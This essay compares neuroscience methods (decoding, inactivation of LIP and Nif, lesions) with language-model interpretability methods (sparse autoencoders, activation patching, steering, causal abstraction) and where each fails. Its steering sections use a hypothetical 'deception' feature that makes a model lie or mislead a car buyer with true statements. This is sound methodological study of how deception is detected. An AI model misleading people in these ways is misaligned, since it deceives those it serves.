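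Korznikov and colleagues used real language models to compare ordinary autoencoders with random baselines, whose features could not move far from their random starting directions or could not move at all. The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. On a test of whether single features match concepts such as positive sentiment, the baselines scored 0.69 and ordinary autoencoders 0.72. The size of the dictionary may be part of the reason, because some of its more than 70,000 features will match almost any concept by chance. The baselines also did as well as ordinary autoencoders on a test that edited facts by changing features, scoring 0.73 compared with 0.72.

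The strongest of these results come from autoencoders in which each feature's direction could still turn by up to about 37 degrees during training, which leaves considerable room to learn. Autoencoders with completely fixed parts did worse on several tests. With fixed feature directions, for instance, the score for editing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Random directions can't do everything that learned ones can, but the usual scores differ much less between the two than researchers had assumed. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising the evaluations, not sparse autoencoders as such.

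Paulo and Belrose (2025) report that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. If a feature for deception appears in one training run but not another, it is hard to claim that the feature is a basic part of the network. Brain decoders have a similar weakness. *A critique of multi-voxel pattern analysis* warns that the way a classifier divides the data varies from run to run, which is one reason not to treat it as a guide to what information the brain uses or where.

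According to Hu and colleagues, a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues found that individual features may change between runs while the subspaces they occupy stay the same. Suppose one autoencoder has a feature for royalty and another for femaleness, while a second autoencoder has one for queens and one for kings. Both pairs could span the same plane, and a linear probe could recover royalty from either. In that case, the information is stable and only its division into features varies. This stability helps someone who wants to know what a network's activations contain, but it doesn't support an argument that depends on one named feature being a real unit of the network.

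### What successful decoding establishes

If a decoder works on held-out data and its success survives suitable controls, the recorded activity contains information about the variable. Its accuracy even gives a minimum amount. For a variable with two equally common values, a decoder that is right with probability p shows that the activity carries at least

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information, where a full bit would settle the matter every time. An accuracy of 90% gives at least 0.53 bits. The classifier mentioned earlier, which predicted with 59% accuracy whether people would add or subtract, gives only about 0.02. These are minimum amounts, because a better decoder might extract more, and for the same reason a decoder's failure doesn't show that the information is absent.

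For some purposes, it is enough that information can be decoded. An engineer who decodes brain activity to move a prosthetic arm needs the arm to go where the patient wants it, whether or not the brain uses the signal in the same way. Hebart and Baker (2017) trace some of the confusion about decoding to its origins in both practical prediction and the study of brain function.

A decoder trained on brain scans may combine signals that the brain cannot combine, because no neuron receives the scanner's measurements as input. But an activation list taken from a transformer's residual stream is the same list that the next layer receives, and the parts of that layer begin by taking weighted sums of its entries, usually after rescaling them. Anything a linear probe can read from the list is therefore available, at least in principle, to the next layer in a single step. For transformers, this answers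 one of Ritchie and colleagues' doubts, about whether decodable information is in a usable form. The next layer still might not use the information, or later layers might cancel its effect.

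## What interventions add to observation

A researcher can test whether a later layer uses some information by changing that information and checking whether anything downstream changes. Physiologists do the same by damaging, silencing or stimulating tissue. If behaviour changes, the tissue matters to that behaviour. It is a stronger claim to say what role the tissue plays, and stronger still to say how that role fits with the roles of other parts.

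Recordings alone rarely establish even the weakest of these. Jones and Kording (2019), in *Quantifying the role of neurons for behavior is a mediation question*, explain why with a stimulus s, recorded activity r and behaviour b. If the stimulus affects behaviour only through the recorded activity, then

effect of r on b = cov(s, b) / cov(s, r)

where cov, the covariance, measures how far two quantities vary together. Suppose a stronger stimulus adds 10 spikes per second to a cell's firing and makes a rightward choice 20 percentage points more likely. The formula credits each extra spike per second with 2 points. But thousands of unrecorded cells respond to the same stimulus, and if they do all the work, the formula still credits 2 points to a cell that contributes nothing.

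Jones and Kording list four kinds of evidence that together make a causal claim believable. The neurons' activity correlates with the stimulus and the behaviour, the behaviour disappears when researchers inactivate the neurons, the behaviour occurs when researchers activate them, and parallel pathways don't show the same activity. Jones and Kording call such experiments "beautiful, rare" and generally not feasible in mammals.

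### The tools

A lesion destroys tissue permanently. Cooling or drugs silence it for minutes or hours, and optogenetics, which uses light to control genetically modified neurons, can silence it for milliseconds. Stimulation makes neurons fire when they otherwise might not. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, a review of work on the auditory cortex, describes a trade-off in all the silencing methods over how much tissue to silence. If researchers silence too much, they may attribute to the target what its neighbours do, and if they silence too little, the spared part may sustain the behaviour.

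With artificial networks, ablation takes the place of a lesion. The researcher replaces a component's output with zeros, or with its average over many texts. In activation patching, the replacement comes from the same component during a different run. Steering resembles stimulation. The researcher picks a direction v and a strength α, and adds them to the activation list h while the model is running:

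h′ = h + αv

### Silencing LIP

Activity in LIP climbs while monkeys judge moving dots, which made the area the obvious place to test whether a strong correlate of a decision helps to produce it. In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) compared LIP with the middle temporal area (MT), which responds to visual motion. They first recorded from both areas while monkeys judged the direction of motion. They then computed each cell's choice probability, which measures how well its firing predicts the monkey's choice when the stimulus is the same. Chance is 0.5, and the average was 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP.

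The experimenters then injected muscimol, a drug that silences nerve cells, where they had found the most typical cells, and used electrodes a millimetre away to confirm that the firing stopped. They estimated that each injection silenced a sphere about 2.5 millimetres in radius. In six sessions with MT silenced, the monkeys' sensitivity to motion fell by 68.5%. It recovered when the experimenters moved the stimulus outside the part of the visual field that the silenced cells covered, so the monkeys weren't just drowsy. In 21 sessions with LIP silenced, sensitivity fell by 3.7%, which was not statistically significant, and the monkeys showed no bias towards either side. The monkeys apparently didn't need LIP for the task, even though its activity predicted their decisions better than MT's did.

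Silencing LIP did have an effect when the monkeys could look at either of two remembered targets for the same reward. It reduced their choices of the target on the side opposite the silenced LIP by about 9 percentage points and made eye movements to that target slightly less accurate. Katz and colleagues also looked for signs that other tissue was compensating for LIP, but performance didn't change within or across sessions. In six further sessions, they put both targets on the side that the silenced LIP represents, so that the other hemisphere could compensate less, and again found no clear impairment. They concluded that LIP's decision signals don't appear to be critical for the decision, but allowed that LIP might contribute alongside other areas that make it unnecessary.

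Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, found evidence for that last possibility. They silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue, after mapping where in LIP the relevant cells were, and examined the first 100 trials separately. Two monkeys judged moving dots and two judged which of two targets had appeared first. All four chose the target opposite the silenced hemisphere less often than before. In sessions with a clear initial bias, they got only about 60% of trials right when that target was correct, compared with 80 to 100% when the other target was correct. The bias had nearly disappeared by 500 trials, even though the tissue stayed silent throughout. In the three monkeys given muscimol, the bias also weakened from session to session. Two of the monkeys still preferred treats on the unaffected side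 at the end of a session, so they had recovered on the trained task but not in general.

This is good evidence that LIP normally affects these choices. It is less secure as an explanation of the earlier null result, because Katz and colleagues looked for recovery within sessions and saw none. Jeurissen and colleagues suggest that the smaller injections had weaker effects and that surviving cells nearby compensated sooner. They also suggest that the earlier motion display didn't encourage monkeys to accumulate evidence, but Katz and colleagues also tried the standard moving dots and found no disruption.

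Neither experiment confirms that LIP accumulates evidence. We would also expect a bias against one side if LIP merely made targets on that side more attractive, as it seemed to do in the free-choice task. Jeurissen and colleagues compare the effect to a change in how likely or how valuable each target is. In defence of accumulation, they point out that the LIP in the other hemisphere, which they left working, carries evidence for both choices, so the monkeys could have kept their sensitivity to motion. If that explanation is right, a one-sided injection can't distinguish whether LIP accumulates evidence or only biases the choice.

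Interrupting activity in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) halfway through a trial could show whether LIP holds a running total of the motion evidence or supplies a preference for one side. If it holds the total, the monkey should lose the motion it saw before the interruption, while later motion keeps its influence. If it supplies a preference, the interruption should shift choices without selectively discarding early motion. Katz and colleagues did a slower version of this test, using a drug that silenced LIP for a whole session. They measured how much each of seven successive pulses of motion influenced the choice, and found that silencing LIP did not change the influence of early or late pulses. However, another area could have had time to take over the total during the session.

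### Song without Nif

Silencing an area can also make it seem more important than it is. Hu and colleagues' zebra finch example comes from *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015), which tested areas that animals were already known to manage without. Rats had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, a skill that survives the loss of motor cortex. When the experimenters silenced motor cortex in five rats by injecting muscimol, the rats performed far worse. One of them later lost its entire motor cortex and, 10 days afterwards, pressed the lever as well as it had before the injection. Briefly stimulating motor cortex also disrupted the skill.

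In the finches, the target was Nif, a small area that excites HVC, which is thought to generate the timing of the song. Birds with Nif destroyed on both sides sang normally when they resumed singing two days later. Birds with Nif temporarily silenced by a drug sang within about 20 minutes, but their song resembled the unstructured babble of a young bird. The same dose injected just above Nif had no effect, so the disruption wasn't caused by the drug leaking into HVC.

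To see what happened during the missing two days, Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on one side while recording from HVC. In the four birds with nearly complete lesions, spontaneous activity in HVC dropped at once and recovered over hours. The song had recovered by the second day, without the practice that relearning would require. A simulation suggested that HVC's neurons had become easier to excite, which made up for the lost input.

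Otchy and colleagues call a brain area "permissive" if a behaviour depends acutely on its activity but not on any information it provides, and "instructive" if it supplies essential information or computation that the system can't get elsewhere. Nif, an area of the songbird brain, seems to be permissive for an adult's song, though they note that it is instructive when a young bird learns one. Someone who had only silenced Nif in adults would probably have concluded that it stores part of the song.

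That doesn't make permanent lesions the better test, because an animal can recover from a lesion even if the lost area had been contributing to the behaviour. *Methods matter*, which compares the two approaches, gives the example of the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, either of which can trigger eye movements. Destroying one causes only passing deficits because the other can take over, but destroying both causes lasting ones. Behaviour can also recover without the old mechanism fully returning. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted many of HVC's inhibitory neurons. The birds sang badly for one to three months and then recovered a song very like the original, but some of the activity in HVC remained abnormal.

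### Two halves of a movement plan

For some questions the way a system recovers is the most informative result. The mice whose movement plan came back after one-sided silencing, but not after two-sided silencing, are an example. Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, also cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the hemispheres. Together these manipulations of premotor cortex can separate several arrangements that would look much alike in a recording:

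| Arrangement | One side silenced | Both sides silenced | Connection cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side keeps its own plan without help | Plan lost on that side | Plan lost | Activity persists |
| The two sides need each other | Plan lost on both sides | Plan lost | Activity lost |
| A third area holds the plan and sends it to both | Plan returns | Plan returns | Activity persists |
| Either side can hold the plan and restore the other | Plan returns | Plan lost | Activity persists |
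| What Li and colleagues found | Plan returned | Plan did not return | Activity persisted |

Only the arrangement with mutual restoration predicts all three results, and no single column would have been enough to identify it. The experimenters could draw this conclusion about organisation without knowing how either side computes the plan.

The case against a third area still has one gap. *Light Up the Brain*, a review of optogenetics, reports that silencing this part of premotor cortex strongly reduced firing in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, and that silencing the thalamus almost abolished firing in the premotor area. Silencing both sides of the cortex might therefore also have erased a plan held partly in the thalamus. The evidence supports two partly redundant halves, but each half may be a loop between cortex and thalamus rather than a piece of cortex alone.

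### A patching experiment, step by step

Suppose a language model is given the text "Anna and Peter were in the kitchen, and Peter handed a cup to". The natural next word is "Anna". A researcher wants to know whether a certain attention head helps the model predict that word. The numbers in this example are invented, but the procedure is the usual one.

1. **Clean run.** The model processes the sentence while the researcher saves every activation. Before a model computes probabilities, it gives each possible next token a score, called a logit. The score for "Anna" is 3 higher than the score for "Peter". Probabilities are proportional to e raised to the score, so "Anna" is about 20 times as probable.
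2. **Altered run.** The researcher changes one word, so that Anna hands over the cup. Now "Peter" is the natural answer, and the difference between the scores is −3.
3. **Copied activation.** The model processes the altered sentence again. When it reaches the chosen head at the last token, the researcher replaces the head's output with the one saved from the clean run. All the later layers compute their own outputs from the changed sum.
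4. **Measured change.** The difference is now −1. "Peter" is still ahead, but by much less.

The usual summary is the fraction of the gap that the copy closed:

(patched − altered) / (clean − altered) = (−1 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 1/3

So the head's output affects the choice between these two answers, but its role is still unclear. It might copy the name "Anna", or it might signal later layers to pick whoever came first in the sentence. Both would favour "Anna" here. To distinguish them, the researcher needs a patch for which they predict different outputs. One option is to use the head's output from a third sentence, in which Tom and Lucy are in the kitchen and Lucy hands over the cup. If the head copies names, the altered run should give a higher score to "Tom", even though that name isn't in the sentence being processed. If the head signals a position, the score for "Anna" should rise.

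The result also depends on what the researcher altered. The first two sentences are identical until the second "Peter", and a transformer works from left to right, so every activation before that word is the same in both runs. Copying any of them changes nothing, even though the model couldn't answer without having read the names. If the researcher had replaced the names throughout, those early activations would have differed and shown up as important. Patching finds the components that carry the difference between two inputs and misses those that work identically on both. Some researchers alter the input with random noise instead, which avoids choosing a second sentence but can produce activations that no real text would.

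The direction of copying also matters. If either of two heads can supply the answer alone, copying an altered activation into one of them leaves the clean run's answer intact, while copying a clean activation into one of them repairs the altered run. If the model needs both heads, altering one breaks the clean run's answer, and restoring one doesn't repair the altered run. A researcher who copies in only one direction may call a head essential or irrelevant when copying in the other direction would show that another head also matters.

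### Self-repair

Networks also compensate for damage. Wang and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences like the one about Anna and Peter. After they ablated the heads that copied the right name to the end, other heads that had contributed little began copying it. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found partial compensation after ablating single heads in several families of models. Hu and colleagues cite this as a counterpart to the songbird result, since the change in output reflects both the missing head and how later parts of the network respond to its absence.

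The model compensates differently from the monkeys. Its weights are fixed, so it doesn't learn from the damage, and the compensation happens within a single run. Part of it comes from a routine step in which a transformer rescales the final activation list to a standard size before producing its scores. If removing a head makes the values in the list smaller overall, the rescaling enlarges whatever is left.

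When a later part of a neural network compensates for an ablated one, researchers can repeat the ablation while holding the later part at its original output. Physiologists couldn't have done this with the rest of a monkey's brain while LIP was silent. Suppose a head adds 2 to the difference between two scores, and ablating it lowers the difference only from 3 to 2.5 because a later head adds an extra 1.5. If researchers ablate the first head again while holding the later one fixed, the difference falls to 1, which reveals the first head's full direct contribution. However, holding later parts fixed also blocks any influence the first head normally has through them.

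Ablation can also exaggerate a component's importance. If a head's output is never close to zero in normal use, setting it to zero gives later layers an input unlike any in training, and they may fail for that reason alone. This resembles HVC's sudden loss of excitation from Nif. Replacing the head's output with its average keeps the usual level of input and removes only the variation, so it is usually a better test of whether the head supplies information. But an average can also be unrealistic, for instance when a head's output is always at one of two extremes.

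### The patching illusion

Researchers often want to patch one direction within an activation list because they assume that features are directions. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching a single direction can appear to reveal a variable where the network doesn't use it.

Patching can change a network's output through a path the network doesn't normally use. For example, a toy network takes a number x, computes three hidden numbers, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The output doesn't depend on h₁, and h₂ is always 0, so x normally affects the output only through h₃. Suppose a researcher patches the direction that points equally along h₁ and h₂, copying its value from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The hidden numbers are (5, 0, 5) in the first run and (1, 0, 1) in the second, so the difference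 along this direction comes entirely from h₁. Patching adds 2 to both h₁ and h₂ in the second run, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as in the first run, even though h₃ is still 1.

That is exactly the output of the other run, so the patch looks like a complete success even though the researcher hasn't changed h₃. The patch used variation in a number that doesn't affect the output to switch on a number that is normally always zero. Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. Patching a direction in one feed-forward block changed the model's choice of name, but most of the effect disappeared after they removed the part of the direction that the block's output weights map to zero.

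Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the definition is too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under it. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. Several of them had developed methods that search for such directions to match a network to an algorithm, so the dispute affects experiments that use those methods too.

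The objection to the definition has some merit. A network can spread one variable over many numbers, and a direction that captures the variable may well include a part that the next weights don't pass on. Finding such a part doesn't prove that the explanation is wrong. But in the toy network, a successful patch supports a false claim about where the information flows. That result doesn't depend on training or evaluation, so the other half of the argument is hard to dismiss.

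A simple check reveals the problem in the toy case. If the researcher copies both h₁ and h₂ in full, the hidden numbers become (5, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1. Copying one direction within a component changed the output more than copying the whole component, which suggests that the partial copy created a state the network doesn't normally enter. The check isn't decisive, because a full copy can also carry other information that cancels the effect, but this result is a good reason to look at the rest of the network before naming the direction.

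### Whether steering confirms a label

Suppose a researcher adds the "deception" direction to a model's activations and the model starts to lie. This is stronger evidence than a probe could give, because it shows that the direction can affect behaviour. It is much less clear whether the result confirms that "deception" is the right label for the direction.

Because the direction is a difference between two averages, adding it moves the model towards the deceptive prompts in every way they differed from the honest ones. If the deceptive prompts also asked for role-play or mentioned secrets, steering will promote that too. A researcher who counts the resulting lies as success has used the same two sets of prompts both to define deception and to produce it.

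Researchers name the features of sparse autoencoders after the texts that activate them, but an accurate name may be a poor guide to a feature's effect on the output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) scored features separately for how well they captured a pattern in the input and for whether they had an understandable effect on the output. Features seldom scored highly on both. Steering improved two- to threefold when the researchers discarded features with weak effects on the output. A successful edit also doesn't show that training found one of the network's own units, since one of Korznikov and colleagues' random baselines edited facts as well as trained autoencoders did.

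Physiologists have argued about the same inference. In an earlier experiment, electrical stimulation of LIP shifted monkeys' choices slightly towards the matching target and changed their response times in a way that fitted accumulation. Katz and colleagues objected that a current can also activate connected areas, and that the effects could have explanations other than accumulation. A steered network is easier to inspect because the researcher knows exactly which numbers changed, but those changes can still affect everything in later layers.

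Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish between taking a network apart to find the role of each component and starting with a concept to find components that match it. Steering with a "deception" direction is usually the second kind of work, so the researcher has to supply the rival roles. The feature might promote words about lying, make statements false, or help settle whether the model misleads someone when it has a reason to. These roles predict different results:

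| Intervention | Promotes words about lying | Makes statements false | Helps settle whether to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the feature while the model summarises a weather report | Tricks and liars appear in the summary | The temperatures are wrong | The summary stays accurate |
| Add it while the model sells a car with a hidden fault and may say only true things | The sales talk mentions dishonesty | The model breaks the rule and says false things | The model uses true statements to hide the fault |
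| Remove it while the model is already using true statements to hide the fault | The model goes on misleading | The model goes on misleading | The model mentions the fault |

The weather report is a control, because steering a feature for misleading people should have little effect when there is nobody to mislead and nothing to gain. A researcher who steers only in situations that invite lying can't tell whether the effect is smaller elsewhere.

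The strength of the intervention, α, also needs testing. If α is large enough, the modified activation h′ will be unlike any the model produces by itself, and adding almost any direction may then disrupt the model's answers. The evidence would be stronger if the effect changed gradually with α, within the range the feature reaches on ordinary text, and a random direction of the same size had a much smaller effect.

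Removing the feature is a better test of whether the model normally relies on it than adding it, which shows only what the feature can do. But if the model still misleads the buyer after the researcher removes the feature, other components may have compensated for the loss, which is called self-repair. The researcher would have to check whether those components had changed their output before concluding that the feature played no part.

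## Whether the evidence singles out one algorithm

Suppose the researcher removes the "deception" feature, rules out self-repair, and finds that the model now tells the buyer about the car's fault. The model's behaviour then depends on the feature, but several procedures could depend on it in the same way. Researchers call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that fits the evidence they are allowed to use. Physiologists have argued since 2015 about whether their evidence meets this standard for LIP, the area where neurons fire faster while a monkey judges moving dots.

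### Ramps and jumps

Suppose a cell's firing rate jumps from 10 to 30 spikes per second at a random moment in a 500-millisecond window, with every moment equally likely. Halfway through the window, the cell has jumped on half the trials, so its average rate across trials is 20. Over the whole window this average rises in a straight line from 10 to 30, although the cell never fires at any rate in between. A cell whose rate climbs steadily from 10 to 30 on every trial has exactly the same average. Looking at a single trial doesn't help much either, because in the middle 50 milliseconds the climbing cell produces one spike on average and the jumping cell produces either 0.5 or 1.5, a difference nobody can see by eye.

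The difference matters because a climbing rate could be the running total itself, whereas a jump might only reflect the result of a total kept elsewhere. Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, fitted a statistical model of each kind to the spikes of 40 LIP cells. In the ramping model, a cell's rate drifts noisily up or down, with a slope that depends on motion strength, and stops if it reaches an upper bound. In the stepping model, the rate begins at an "undecided" level and can jump once, to a high or a low level. Neither fit used the monkey's choices.

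The stepping model described 31 of the 40 cells better than the ramping model did. Among cells with strong evidence either way, 25 fit stepping better and 6 fit ramping better. Both models reproduced the average firing fairly well, but the stepping model also explained 40% of the pattern in how much firing varied from trial to trial, while the ramping model did worse on that pattern than a flat line would have. Latimer and colleagues warned that cells might jump at different times on the same trial, in which case the population could still ramp.

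Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making"*, rejected the conclusion. If the jump marks the end of the decision, a cell should stay near its neutral rate until shortly before the monkey responds. In experiments where monkeys responded as soon as they were ready, the cells didn't do this, even on slow trials. If the cells instead jump at scattered times while the monkey deliberates, it is hard to explain another experiment, in which monkeys saw a series of shapes, each worth a certain amount of evidence. The cells' rates changed by graded amounts with each shape. If many cells had already made their one jump, the changes should have been smaller for later shapes, but they weren't.

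Shadlen and colleagues also thought the comparison was unfair to the ramping model. They couldn't tell exactly how much of the motion the monkey had used on each trial, but they estimated about 70 to 300 milliseconds, while the dots moved for 500 to 1,000. If a monkey starts accumulating evidence at a different moment on each trial, the firing rate will also start to climb at a different moment. The stepping model could place its jump at any time, but the ramping model had to start its climb at a fixed time. Shadlen and colleagues also raised a serious objection based on Latimer and colleagues' own simulations, where the right answer was known: the analysis could favour stepping even when a ramping process had generated the spikes.

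In their *Response to Comment* (2016), Latimer and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that the stepping model described most cells statistically better than the diffusion model did. That claim is easier to defend, but it leaves open which procedure the cells carry out. The result also depended on details of the ramping model. In *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons* (2019), Zoltowski and colleagues gave the ramping model a baseline above zero and compressed its highest rates. It then accounted for about as many cells as the stepping model did, but for many of those cells the fitted ramp moved so randomly that it was not very different from a step.

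Recording many cells at once should help. Talluri and Nienborg (2024), in *Tracking the evolution of a single choice*, compare it to watching a whole flock of birds turn, which is hard to understand by following one bird. Such recordings were difficult in LIP because, according to *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates*, cells that respond to the same part of space aren't grouped together there. When Steinemann and colleagues managed it, the combined signal on single trials wandered up and down rather than following a smooth ramp. Its variance grew with time, and its values at different times were correlated roughly as they would be in diffusion, the noisy accumulation that the theory predicts.

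These two statistics can't rule out a jump, however. If a signal starts at zero and diffuses freely, its variance grows in proportion to time, and the correlation between its values at an earlier time s and a later time t is

√(s / t)

Suppose instead that the signal stays at zero and then jumps once, to +1 or −1 with equal probability, at a moment equally likely to be anywhere in the window. Its variance at time t equals the probability that it has already jumped, which also grows in proportion to time. The product of its values at s and t is 1 if it jumped before s and 0 otherwise, so the correlation is again √(s / t).

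The wandering of the recorded traces is better evidence against a jump. Apart from noise, a jumping signal would have only three values, but the traces passed through many. So the population signal in LIP is probably graded. Individual cells might still jump, because jumps at different times can add up to a population signal that ramps, as *Cortical circuit-based lossless neural integrator for perceptual decision-making* notes.

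Both sides may also have left out the right model. In *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025) recorded from frontal cortex and striatum while 12 rats listened to clicks on their left and right and turned towards the side with more. They used a method that estimates how the population's activity changes over time without assuming accumulation or jumps. They had first checked on synthetic data that it could tell existing theories apart. Early in a trial, the clicks drove the changes in activity. Later, the changes depended mostly on the population's own earlier activity and went in a different direction. A simplified model of this process produced both cells that ramp and cells that step.

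Luo and colleagues interpreted the switch as the moment when the rat decides. If so, clicks before the switch should affect the choice and clicks after it should not, and the rats' choices confirmed this prediction. The experiment can't settle the argument about LIP, since it studied other brain areas in another species. But it avoided the weakness of the LIP comparison, which could only show which of two models fitted better.

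### Two ways to add three numbers

Researchers who study artificial networks can do more than compare how well two models fit a recording. They can change a variable in a proposed algorithm, make the matching change in the network, and see whether the two give the same output. If this works for every permitted change, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. The definition requires a map τ that translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables, and it requires that

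τ(network after a change) = algorithm after the matching change

The usual test is an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on one input, called the base, but replaces the activation of one part of the network with the activation that part had on another input, called the source. This is activation patching, except that the researcher first uses the algorithm to predict the result. The share of correct predictions is called interchange intervention accuracy.

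Take the task of adding three digits x, y and z. One algorithm computes S = x + y and then S + z. Another computes T = y + z and then x + T. They give the same answer for every input, so no amount of ordinary testing could distinguish them. But they respond differently to an interchange. Let the base be 1, 2, 3 and the source 4, 5, 7:

- In the first algorithm, S changes from 3 to 9, and the output is 9 + 3 = 12.
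- In the second, T changes from 5 to 12, and the output is 1 + 12 = 13.

The evidence does single out one of the two algorithms for a small hand-built network with two hidden numbers, h₁ = x + y and h₂ = z, and an output of h₁ + h₂. Copying h₁ from the source gives 9 + 3 = 12, as the first algorithm predicts. The second algorithm can't fit this network. The inputs 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 3 both produce the hidden numbers 3 and 3, so the network must treat them identically from then on. But after the interchange, the second algorithm requires an output of 13 for one and 14 for the other.

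The evidence doesn't single out one algorithm for a network that keeps x, y and z as three separate hidden numbers and adds them all in the last step. Copying x and y from the source gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, which matches an algorithm that adds x and y first. Copying y and z gives 1 + 5 + 7 = 13, which matches one that adds y and z first. Both algorithms pass every test, although the network never computes either partial sum. The sum of x and y, labelled S, exists only in the researcher's map, which adds the two hidden numbers.

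Allowing each variable only one direction in the network's activations isn't strict enough to prevent this. For example, raising the first two hidden numbers by 3 each turns 1, 2, 3 into 4, 5, 3, which gives 12, and raising the last two by 3.5 each gives 13. Allowing each variable only one hidden number would correctly reject both algorithms, but it would also reject true explanations of any network that spreads a variable over many numbers, as language models seem to do.

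### When the map does the computing

A more flexible map can make an algorithm fit even when the network does something else first. Suppose the first network keeps a small trace of x, so that h₁ = x + y + x/100, and the output is h₁ + h₂ rounded to the nearest whole number. The network still adds x and y first, and the rounding removes the trace.

For the base 1, 2, 3 the hidden numbers are 3.01 and 3. A suitable map can read x from the hundredths of h₁, subtract it from the whole-number part to get y, and read z from h₂. It can then rewrite the hidden state as two new variables, one holding x and the other holding y and z. The researcher copies the second variable from the source, which gives x = 1, y = 5 and z = 7, and the map converts these back into the hidden numbers 6.01 and 7. The output is 13. The second algorithm now passes every test, because the map has recovered the original inputs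 from a trace that the network does not use.

A linear map can't do this. In this network, h₁ depends slightly more strongly on x than on y, so any single direction that transfers the source's y also transfers its x.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a general version. If researchers may use any reversible map, however complicated, then any algorithm for a task fits any network that meets five conditions:

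1. The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, which is true of text.
2. No layer loses any information about the input. The first adding network breaks this condition, and the one with the trace satisfies it.
3. In every layer, some pattern of activations would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

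Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost certainly meet the second condition if their numbers have unlimited precision, but real computers round numbers. They acknowledge that the third condition can also fail in some networks. The result covers only interventions that use values the network or algorithm could reach from real inputs. Researchers normally use interventions of this kind.

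A proof that such a map exists doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing complexity. In one task, a small network saw two pairs of items and had to distinguish cases where both pairs matched or neither did from cases where only one did. With linear maps, the expected algorithm fitted the early layers much better than the third, which seemed to show where the network keeps its intermediate results. With non-linear maps, the algorithm fitted almost perfectly in every layer. The most complex map gave a fit of over 80% even in a network with random weights. One strange algorithm, which begins by copying the first item, stayed at around 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues attributed this to the limited capacity of the maps they trained.

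They then used Pythia language models and sentences like the one about Anna and Peter. The proposed algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the person handing something over was named first or second. With a non-linear map, the algorithm scored 100% on models with random weights, at every size, even though those models couldn't do the task.

This is possible because the accuracy counts only outputs after an interchange. Without an interchange, the map and its inverse cancel, and the model answers as badly as before. Interchanging values lets the inverse produce activations that the model would never reach by itself, and training the map can select those that the later layers happen to turn into the right name. A powerful probe that memorises its labels poses much the same problem, and a random network is a useful control in both cases.

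Causal abstraction may still be useful, for two reasons. First, the maps failed when Sutter and colleagues tested them on names that hadn't appeared in training. A map that had found the model's record of who was named first should presumably work for new names, so testing on new kinds of input can expose at least some false matches. Second, linear maps gave much more plausible results than non-linear ones. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, and the linear map's score rose roughly as the model's performance did, whereas the most complex map scored almost perfectly from the start.

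Sutter and colleagues find it intuitive that researchers should always use linear maps, but they say they can't justify this formally, and they note that the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself. There is also evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, and a linear map could miss it. So anyone who reports that a network implements an algorithm "under a linear map" is assuming something about how the network stores information that the interchange experiment did not test.

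### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Restricting the maps doesn't guarantee a single explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) chose networks so small that they could list the possible explanations. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a".

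Méloux and colleagues searched the example network in the two ways that interpretability researchers usually do. In the first, a researcher looks for a circuit that gives the right answers on its own and then interprets its neurons. The network contained 85 such circuits, with about 536 consistent interpretations each on average, or 45,543 in all. In the second, the researcher starts with an algorithm and looks for places in the network that match it under interchange interventions. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

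One neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose its activation is a + b, where a and b are each 0 or 1. The four possible pairs of inputs then give 0, 1, 1 and 2. The neuron computes "a or b" if we count activations above 0.5 as "on", and "a and b" if we raise the cutoff to 1.5. Its interpretation also has to agree with those of the neurons before and after it, but this evidently leaves a lot of freedom.

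As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. The circuit-first count is too low because the researchers had to leave out the densest circuits. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one place where an algorithm matched.

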